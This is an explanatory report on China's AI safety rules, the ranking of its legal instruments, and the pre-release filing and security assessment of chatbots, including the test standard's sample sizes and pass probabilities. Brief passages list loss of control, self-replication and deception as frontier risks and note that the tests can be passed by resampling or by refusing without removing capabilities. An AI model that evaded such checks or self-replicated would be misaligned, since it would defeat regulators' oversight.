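# AI safety regulation and research institutions in China, and the role of the Shanghai AI Laboratory

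## What "AI safety" means in China and who makes the rules

China governs artificial intelligence through laws, ministry rules, technical standards and policy documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, leads most of this work. Its binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November, notes that China still had no national law devoted to AI. State-backed institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, study the dangers of advanced models and ways to contain them.

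To judge whether China regulates AI safety, a foreign reader needs to know what the Chinese word for "safety" means and what legal rank a document has. English translations tend to obscure both. The Chinese word has a much wider meaning than the English one. Legal rank matters because a ministry and a standards committee can describe the same danger in the same words, but officials can impose fines only under the ministry's rule.

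### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which is protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security, which is protection from people who intend harm. English speakers usually distinguish the two, but in Chinese only the context shows which is meant. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that the term ranges from the cybersecurity of AI models to "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may therefore mean a model that malfunctions, a criminal who uses one to write malware, a hacker who breaks into one, or a chatbot that answers a question about the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989.

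Translators differ in how they handle the Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan uses "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, as does ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an English digest of a Chinese think tank's report. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its guidance *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in 2024. The official English text uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle for the same Chinese word.

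Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the meaning of the phrase may have shifted. Sheehan took the earlier uses to be about national security and sovereign control over the technology. In 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, interpreted the slogan's use in an essay on national security as a sign of concern that people might lose control of AI itself.

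### Common ground or censorship

Some analysts think this broad concept leaves room for cooperation with foreign safety researchers. Sheehan's main evidence is a July 2024 decision by a Communist Party leadership meeting, the Third Plenum, which called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. That call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers generative AI's content. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, not chatbots' political answers. He is less sure which threats it meant, because the official commentary that followed ranged from employment and privacy to the control of large models.

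Later documents are more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a second version of the TC260 framework, whose drafters discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control at some length. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the US research institute MIRI. Rival countries can have reason to cooperate even if they don't trust each other. Sheehan points out that during the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because it was better off if its adversary had it. He adds that no equivalent technology yet exists for AI, and that the United States and China would first have to recognise a common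 threat.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, thinks claims of convergence are exaggerated. He points to a national standard of March 2025 that requires developers of generative AI to guard against 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list and include "undermining national unity and social stability". Sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. Human rights advocates make a similar complaint. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that information control is a core design requirement for Chinese models. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, avoided a request to evaluate Xi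 but evaluated Donald Trump in detail. HRIC fears that China's growing role abroad will make censorship seem a normal part of AI safety.

The weakest part of Colville's argument is his inference that the AI safety commitments 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 probably also put political security first, because ten of those companies contributed to the 2025 standard. A company has commercial reasons to help write a content standard that it must meet, and it could still be sincere about its commitments on dangerous capabilities. There is little dispute about what drives the binding rules. Even Sheehan and Singer, whom Colville criticises for seeing too much consensus, write that the main driver has been control of politically sensitive content.

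The main disagreement is over how much the non-binding documents reveal about future regulation, and the evidence is mixed. The first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, dealt with current harms and left out the risks of more advanced systems, according to *AI Safety in China*. A major state-affiliated think tank has since acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, but *AI Safety in China* reports that it gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. However, Kwan Yee Ng argues in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on Concordia AI's research, that regulators could adapt existing tools to new purposes. Developers already assess their own models before registering them with the authorities, so a regulator worried about biological weapons could add that subject to the assessment.

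Some of the 31 risks also worry foreign regulators, while others are matters of political censorship. A model's developer has to deal with both kinds to comply, so the statement that a Chinese model "meets safety requirements" is incomplete.

### Frontier risks, loss of control and open weights

Frontier risks are severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as a terrorist group using one to learn how to make a biological weapon. The second TC260 framework describes this danger and proposes that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data.

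Loss of control is a frontier risk in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. For example, a system could copy itself onto other computers, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. According to Ng, a TC260 document from February 2024 already listed self-replication as a long-term risk, along with deception and self-modification.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. One very large example is Kimi K3, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* places among models with at least two trillion parameters. Chinese official documents usually call open-weight models "open-source". Publishing the weights lets a university or a small company build on a strong model cheaply, but the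 developer cannot recall the copies, and a criminal can retrain one to remove its safeguards.

### The ladder of instruments

Chinese institutions issue many kinds of documents about AI, and a document's legal force is not always clear from its title. The table lists the kinds from strongest to weakest. The Administrative Penalty Law sets the limits on penalties, and the Standardization Law determines the status of standards.

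| Instrument | Who issues it | What follows from a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee | Any administrative penalty, including detention; only a law can make an act a crime | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fines, confiscation, closure or loss of a licence, but not detention | Network data security regulations of 2024 |
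| Departmental rule | One ministry or agency, or several together | A warning, public criticism or a capped fine; heavier penalties need a basis in a law or State Council regulation | Interim measures on generative AI of 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities, with the State Council's approval or authorisation | Nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails it; the penalties come from other laws | Standard on labelling AI-generated content |
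| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | No penalty in itself, though a regulator may use it to decide on an approval | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| Technical document | A standards committee, such as TC260 | No penalty in itself | TC260's document of February 2024 on generative AI |
| Policy opinion | Party bodies, the State Council or ministries | No penalty in itself; officials take direction from it | The CAC's 2021 opinions on algorithms |

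China's lawmakers have so far done little to regulate AI through national laws. They added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee adopted laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica, but none of the new laws named in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is about AI. The report's only AI item is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Most of the detailed duties come from lower-level rules, and MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm's briefing, describes the result as a patchwork of sectoral rules, technical standards and operational requirements.

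Recommended standards are voluntary on paper, but a developer who ignores them may be unable to launch a product, even without being fined. A company must file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public, a step known as *bei'an*, and the CAC looks for compliance with its standards.

Policy opinions guide how officials and courts apply existing law. The National Data Administration, a government agency for data policy, issued draft opinions in November 2026 that create no penalties of their own. According to etnet's summary, *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), an AI company that takes reasonable measures against illegal output could cite them as grounds for reduced liability, while a company that takes none and causes harm would be liable under existing law.

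The ladder also ranks documents only by legal force. A Party decision, such as the Third Plenum's, is not legislation, and nobody can sue a company for breaching it. But Ng counts such decisions among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks, and ministries are expected to act on them.

### Which ministries do what

The CAC writes or leads the drafting of most binding AI rules and runs the filing system. It is a Party body as well as a government agency, which helps explain why so much of its work concerns political content.

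The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and shapes its technical standards. One of its vice ministers said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, Xinhua, August 2026). The NPC Standing Committee removed the minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research and has sponsored ethical guidelines for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) coordinates economic policy. One of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, announced on 3 November that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law.

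The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. It has proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, which could cover the weights of the largest models. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime. AI Safety in China lists an official from the ministry's Third Research Institute as a vice-chair of a new AI safety standards group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. HRIC cites an analysis of this ministry's social media posts in which its idea of foreign intelligence gathering gradually widened to include most areas of everyday life, which matters to anyone planning an exchange.

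### How drafts and standards come before binding rules

In China, binding rules often follow a long series of weaker documents. The CAC's 2021 opinions on algorithms carried no penalties, but binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes soon followed. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the US think tank CSIS, treats the opinions as the start of an ambitious regulatory programme. Local governments also try out policies that the central government may later adopt. Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or more general AI by 2024. These policies were mostly meant to promote development, but included some provisions on testing and ethics.

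Scholars take part early in Chinese AI policymaking. According to Sheehan, academics have more influence on policy debates in China than in the United States, and company executives have less. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called in its ethical norms for keeping AI "always under human control", and two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained nearly the same words. Law professors also write complete AI bills. Ng describes two, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both contain provisions on frontier safety, special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, and exemptions for open-source AI. The drafts have no legal standing and the legislature may ignore them, but they show which options the people officials consult consider realistic.

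Public drafts can change a good deal before they take effect. When regulators finalized their rules on AI companions, they dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale and strengthened protections for children, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Severe risks can also be dropped when guidance is turned into a national standard. In its technical document of February 2024, TC260 advised AI providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority. It left the passage on these long-term risks out of the first draft, in May 2024.

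## Which Chinese AI rules bind today, and on whom

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments published measures on the ethics review of AI research, and English accounts differed on what they were. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called them a "trial guideline", while AI Safety in China called them a regulation. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) wrote that the measures require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. A reader can work out which description is right by asking five questions about the document itself.

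1. Who issued it? The issuing bodies appear at the top, and a joint document usually names the lead agency first.
2. Which rung of the ladder does it stand on? Agencies publish departmental rules as numbered orders signed by their heads. A notice has a ministry file number instead and ranks lower. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create penalties, so a notice has to rely on penalties that exist elsewhere.
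3. Whom does it cover? The answer is usually in Article 2.
4. What triggers the duty? It may be a product launch, a number of users or the start of a research project.
5. What is the penalty? An article near the end either sets a fine or refers to other laws.

A Chinese rule can be binding even if its title includes the word "interim" or "trial." Companies have had to obey China's main rule on chatbots since 2023, though it is still labeled "interim."

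### Generative AI services

The CAC and six other agencies issued the interim measures on generative AI as Order No. 15, which makes them a departmental rule. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content (Article 2). A company that lets other software use its model through an API also counts as a provider (Article 22).

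Article 4 bans output that incites subversion, damages national unity or promotes terrorism, and requires measures against discrimination. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report this too.

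These duties apply to every service offered to the public. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning they could influence what many people think or do. Inspectors can also require providers to explain the sources, scale and type of their training data, and how the algorithm works (Article 19).

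The measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers officials to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. Where those have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final version dropped the public draft's fines and the power to end a service altogether.

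### Recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and labels

Two older departmental rules cover particular techniques. One of them, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, has been in force since March 2022 and applies to companies that use algorithms to choose what people see or to assign work online. The law firm Han Kun (2023) lists the categories covered as content generation, personalised recommendations, ranking, search filtering, and dispatch and decision-making. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations (Article 17), and a company whose service could influence public opinion must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch (Article 24). Fines run from RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000 (Article 31).

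The provisions on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the official term for technology that generates or alters content such as faces, voices and text. The provisions, Order No. 12 of the CAC and two ministries, apply to online information services in mainland China that use this technology (Article 2). A tool that edits faces or voices must prompt its user to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited (Article 14). Article 19 extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to a service. Han Kun notes that the developer of an underlying model may have to file even when another company runs the app.

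The labelling measures of September 2025 are meant to show the public which content is synthetic. Providers must add visible or audible labels where the content could mislead people (Article 4) and put a hidden label in the file's metadata (Article 5). Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers if it is there (Article 6). Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label (Article 10). The CAC and three other agencies issued these measures as a notice, so the penalties for breaking them come from other laws and rules.

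A mandatory standard sets out the technical details of the labels. Its legal backing includes Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network products and services to meet mandatory standards. Article 62, the law's penalty clause for violations of Article 24, covers malicious programs, unrepaired defects and ending security maintenance early, but not missing labels. An official would therefore need another legal basis to fine a company for failing to label.

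### Human-like companions

The newest rules, the measures on human-like interaction services, took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They apply to services that imitate a person and offer "continuous emotional interaction" to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

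Some of the duties concern manipulation, which also interests AI safety researchers abroad. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, providers may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests (Article 8). Replacing human contact or controlling users' minds may not be a goal of the service (Article 10). If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use the services open to them (Article 14). Providers must also make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).

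A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service or adds a human-like function, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Article 22). It must send the report to the provincial cyberspace office. App stores must check for the assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules (Article 25), so a provider can lose customers before officials fine it.

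Unlike the generative AI measures, these measures set their own fines. Where no higher law applies, a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, can lose the right to offer the service and be fined RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000. If the breach endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine rises to between RMB 100,000 and RMB 200,000, or about $29,000 at most (Article 30). Both maximums match the caps that the State Council set in 2021 on fines that ministries create in their own rules.

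### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

Larger fines require a law, and the amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its AI clause (Article 20) commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment", according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). A ministry could cite this clause when drafting a new rule. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as part of a shift towards sector-specific rules.

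The penalties matter more to an AI company. A "network operator" includes anyone who provides a network service (Article 76), including anyone who runs an online chatbot. Operators must protect their systems from intrusion and data theft (Article 23) and have a plan for security incidents (Article 27). Fines for neglecting these duties start at RMB 10,000 and reach RMB 10 million, about $1.5 million, if the consequences are exceptionally severe (Article 61). According to the Library of Congress (2026), the maximum for operators of critical infrastructure was previously RMB 1 million.

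Article 69 sets the same upper limit for failures to control banned information. It clearly applies to an operator that ignores an official order to stop transmitting such information. Whether it applies to a chatbot's own answers is less certain, because the related duty to remove content without an order concerns information "published by their users" (Article 49). The generative AI measures reduce this uncertainty by making the provider responsible as a producer of online content (Article 9), but they do not amend the law.

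### What falls outside the generative AI measures

The most important limit, in the third paragraph of Article 2, exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of Han Kun say the drafters added this exemption after public comments. They welcomed it because it relieved developers of compliance work during research and let companies use AI internally with less legal risk.

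The measures apply to a model only once a company opens it to the mainland public, regardless of what the model can do. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The measures do not apply while its engineers test the model, even if the company then uses it for a year to write its own software or sells access only to customers in Singapore. Sales in Hong Kong would not count either, since CSET's translators explain that the Chinese phrase for "within the PRC" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

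The measures do not define "the public", so they may or may not cover a model sold to a few selected businesses. They also do not specify whether a developer that publishes a model's weights, but runs no service with them, is a provider. Foreign services are not exempt. If one reaches mainland users and breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked (Article 20).

This scope suits a rule about content, because a model cannot spread political material to people who cannot use it. But some frontier risks do not depend on public access. An employee could misuse the Hangzhou company's model, a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights, or the engineers could lose control of it during a test. The Cybersecurity Law offers partial protection against theft by requiring the company to defend its network, but it does not require anyone to assess how dangerous the model is.

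### Ethics review reaches into research

The ethics measures cover part of this gap. They apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may threaten human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development (Article 2), even if nothing is launched publicly. They are notice No. 75 of 2026, dated 20 March, according to the text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences.

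Universities, research institutes and companies that carry out AI work must set up an ethics committee (Article 9). The draft required one only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China found that the final version dropped those words. The leader of a project covered by the measures applies to the committee with the research plan, the data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan (Article 12). An organisation without a capable committee can send the application to an outside service centre.

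At least five committee members must attend a full review (Article 14). They must consider, among other things, whether the system withstands extreme conditions and whether users can control it and intervene in its operation (Article 15). The committee normally decides within 30 days and may approve the project, reject it or ask for changes (Article 16). It then checks approved work at least once a year and can suspend or end it (Article 17). Among the rules in force, this review process comes closest to addressing loss of control.

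Some projects need a second review by outside experts. According to China Electronics News, these are:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The list does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. A project can also be exempt from the second review if it already needs a filing or approval that includes ethical requirements (Article 26).

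The weakness is that a developer's own committee usually makes the first decision. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces this self-review to general measures on science ethics from 2023. The AI measures set no capability level at which a committee must refuse approval, so two committees could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Penalties must come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Science and Technology Progress Law (Article 32).

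The committees also have little experience. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). The pilot is for working out procedures and does not postpone the duty, which took effect across mainland China the day the ministry issued the measures (Article 37).

| Instrument | Status | Who must comply | Frontier risks |
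|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions (2022) | Departmental rule | Online services in mainland China that use these algorithms | No |
| Deep synthesis provisions (2023) | Departmental rule | Service providers and their technical supporters | No |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Departmental rule | Providers of services to the mainland public | Not by name; they restrict illegal output |
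| Labelling measures (2025) | Notice, with a mandatory standard | AI providers, platforms, app stores and users | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Law | Network operators; the AI article addresses the state | Only as a general task of the state |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Notice | Organisations doing AI research with ethical risks | Partly, through review of human control |
| Human-like interaction measures (2026) | Departmental rule | Providers of emotional companion services | No, though they restrict manipulation |

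### What is known about enforcement

In June 2025 the CAC published results from the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign's targets included services launched without registration and apps that digitally undress people in photographs. The CAC reported that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

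These numbers show that the rules have consequences, but they come only from the regulator and combine very different cases. They do not include how many companies paid a fine, how large the fines were or which rule each product broke. Nobody can use them to calculate how likely a provider is to face a penalty under the generative AI measures.

The Cybersecurity Law (Article 58) and the human-like interaction measures (Article 29) both let officials summon a company's head to a meeting and demand changes. These meetings need not end in a formal penalty, so a count of fines would miss some of the pressure on companies.

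Most of the evidence on compliance stays inside the government. Providers of companion services send their assessments to provincial officials, who share them with other departments and must review them every year, but the measures do not require anyone to publish them. The ethics measures require organisations to register their committees and file annual reports on a national platform, but not to make the reports public. Inspectors of generative AI services must keep trade secrets confidential. Outsiders can therefore seldom verify that a company has complied.

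Commercial pressure may also make the stricter parts of the recommended standard on generative AI services hard to enforce. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the standard with a short commentary, says it is unclear how far they can be enforced, given fierce competition and the fast release of new models.

### "China has no binding AI safety rules"

The claim is false if "safety" means *anquan*. Four of the seven instruments in the table are departmental rules and one is a law. A provider that breaks them can lose its service, and a company can be fined millions under the Cybersecurity Law. The claim is also false if "safety" means only protection from physical and psychological harm, because a companion app must respond when a user talks about suicide.

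For frontier risks, none of the seven instruments requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or sets a level of danger above which the developer must not train or use the model. Article 4 of the generative AI measures may well make it illegal for a public chatbot to give such help, since its output must not break other laws. But this rule limits only the chatbot's answers, so a developer can comply by training the model to refuse without removing the underlying ability.

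The ethics measures are the best counterexample, because they give a committee legal authority to refuse a project or stop it halfway over concerns about loss of control. It is not publicly known whether any committee has used that authority against a frontier model.

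## Taking a chatbot through China's pre-release security assessment

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a free chatbot in Chinese and English. The generative AI measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing. The measures contain little detail on how either works, so practical information comes from local government guides, a national standard and lawyers who have taken clients through the process.

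### Two filings and two reviews

*Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a "dual filing" system in which the company must submit an algorithm filing to the central CAC and a generative AI filing to the provincial cyberspace office. The algorithm filing dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and consists mainly of a self-assessment and a description of the algorithm to be published. Chinese lawyers interviewed in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, considered the algorithm filing largely a formality and the generative AI filing much harder.

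The Guangzhou government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the steps of the generative AI filing:

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
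4. The provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which carries out its own document review and technical review.
5. The CAC issues a filing number. If it rejects the application, the company has to start the filing again.

The company submits the security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the people who label its training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its content filters, so officials can see both what a user would see and what the model itself produces.

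It is less clear who does the testing. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, which they did not name. Accounts differed on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward the documents, and practice may vary by province.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had observed many firms merely registering their assessments with the local office. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept registrations until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan's view. A company cannot formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but this can take a long time, and its chatbot stays offline meanwhile.

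### The shorter route for services built on a filed model

If the Guangzhou company called another company's filed model through an API, it would only need to register with the local cyberspace office. The Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report for this. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the full filing by 31 October 2026 and 955 applications or functions had registered.

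AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* advises that a company adapting someone else's model is much more likely to need a full filing if it changes the model's weights than if it changes its prompts. AppInChina is a consultancy that sells filing services.

### What the standard tests

The company can base its self-assessment on GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on generative AI security, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET traces it to TC260's February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The official Chinese text describes its purpose as supporting filing, testing and evaluation.

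The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must check a random sample. It may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks again after collection and must filter all the data before training. The assessors then sample the filtered data and test the model's answers.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
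|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
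| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

Only the 90% mark appears in the standard's main requirements, and it applies to the model's output before filters remove any bad answers. The other pass marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods.

The company draws the questions from banks it builds itself. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks in the standard. Two other banks, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer, must have at least 500 each. The company must update all three banks at least once a month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly.

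The limit on needless refusals prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about China. The bank of questions the chatbot is expected to answer must cover subjects including the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model therefore has to discuss politics acceptably, which is harder than avoiding the subject.

### How much depends on luck

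A sample of 300 questions is small enough for luck to affect the result. Take a model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse, just below the required 95%. It wrongly answers 6% of them, or 18 out of 300 on average, but it passes if the number in the sample is 15 or lower. If X is the number of wrongly answered questions and each question is an independent draw, X follows a binomial distribution:

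P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(300 − k), for k from 0 to 15, ≈ 0.28

The model passes about 28% of the time. A model with a true refusal rate of 92% passes about 3% of the time, and one at 97% passes about 98% of the time. A model whose true rate is exactly the required 95% still fails about 40% of the time.

The formula assumes a very large bank of questions. If the bank holds only the minimum of 500 and the model would refuse 470 of them, the model's chance of passing falls to about 17%, because the sample covers more than half the bank. But the standard does not limit the number of attempts. With a large bank, a developer that drew three separate samples without changing the model would have a more than 60% chance of passing at least once. If the sample were 3,000 questions from a large bank, the 94% model would pass only about 1% of the time. However, people have to check the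 refusals by hand, so this would take ten times as much work.

The training data check is much more precise. If 5% of the data were unacceptable, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 bad items on average, and the chance of finding 160 or fewer would be well below 1%. But the check tolerates a 4% failure rate, which in a collection of one billion documents means 40 million unacceptable ones, although the automated check may catch some of them.

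The 90% mark for answers is also weak because it is an average over all the risks, so a model could pass while failing every question on one of them. The bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, and if it holds 2,000 in total, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model could get all 25 wrong, along with 75 other questions, and still pass.

### What the 31 risks cover

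The standard's list has five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
- five commercial breaches, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets;
- seven violations of personal rights, such as privacy, reputation and physical or mental health;
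- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in services with high safety needs, such as medical advice.

The first two groups contain 17 of the 31 risks. The main bank must include at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The bank of questions the chatbot should refuse has to cover only the first two groups.

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to act without human control, break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. A tester could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism, national security or harm to health, but the standard does not require one. Even then, a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to would pass, and would also comply with the generative AI measures. The standard requires refusal only where a question is "obviously" extreme or obviously invites illegal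 content, so a developer does not have to test whether a disguised question would get the same information out of the model.

The standard's cybersecurity requirements concern attacks on the model. Developers must look for backdoors and monitor user input for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data. They do not have to measure how well the model could attack others, or test what it does when given tools and a task without supervision. TC260 dropped the first draft's advice on long-term risks, including self-replication, and did not restore it in the final text.

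### After launch

Once the Guangzhou company has its number, it must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. Under the standard, it also has to monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content. It needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. In April 2026 the CAC began a new enforcement campaign against abuses of AI applications, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

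After an important update to the model, the company must carry out another assessment, which the standard allows it to organise itself. In September and October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change in the filing details of only one service. Companies update their models often, so most updates probably do not appear in the public record, though officials may hear of them in other ways.

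### Costs and delays

Neither the CAC nor the Guangzhou guide gives a normal processing time. *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that some companies initially waited several months, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three months for a registration. These figures are rough, since the vendor has an interest in making the process look demanding.

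Apple may have waited much longer. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), a technology news report, dates the filing of Apple's AI service to 8 July 2026, but the filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, the process took almost 13 months. The report does not explain the digits, and a delay could also have had commercial or diplomatic causes.

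The number of approved services has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives CAC totals of 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and officials approved another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The growth fits Sheehan's view that enforcement has become smoother as regulators have gained experience, but it could also reflect a rise in applications. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate or an average wait.

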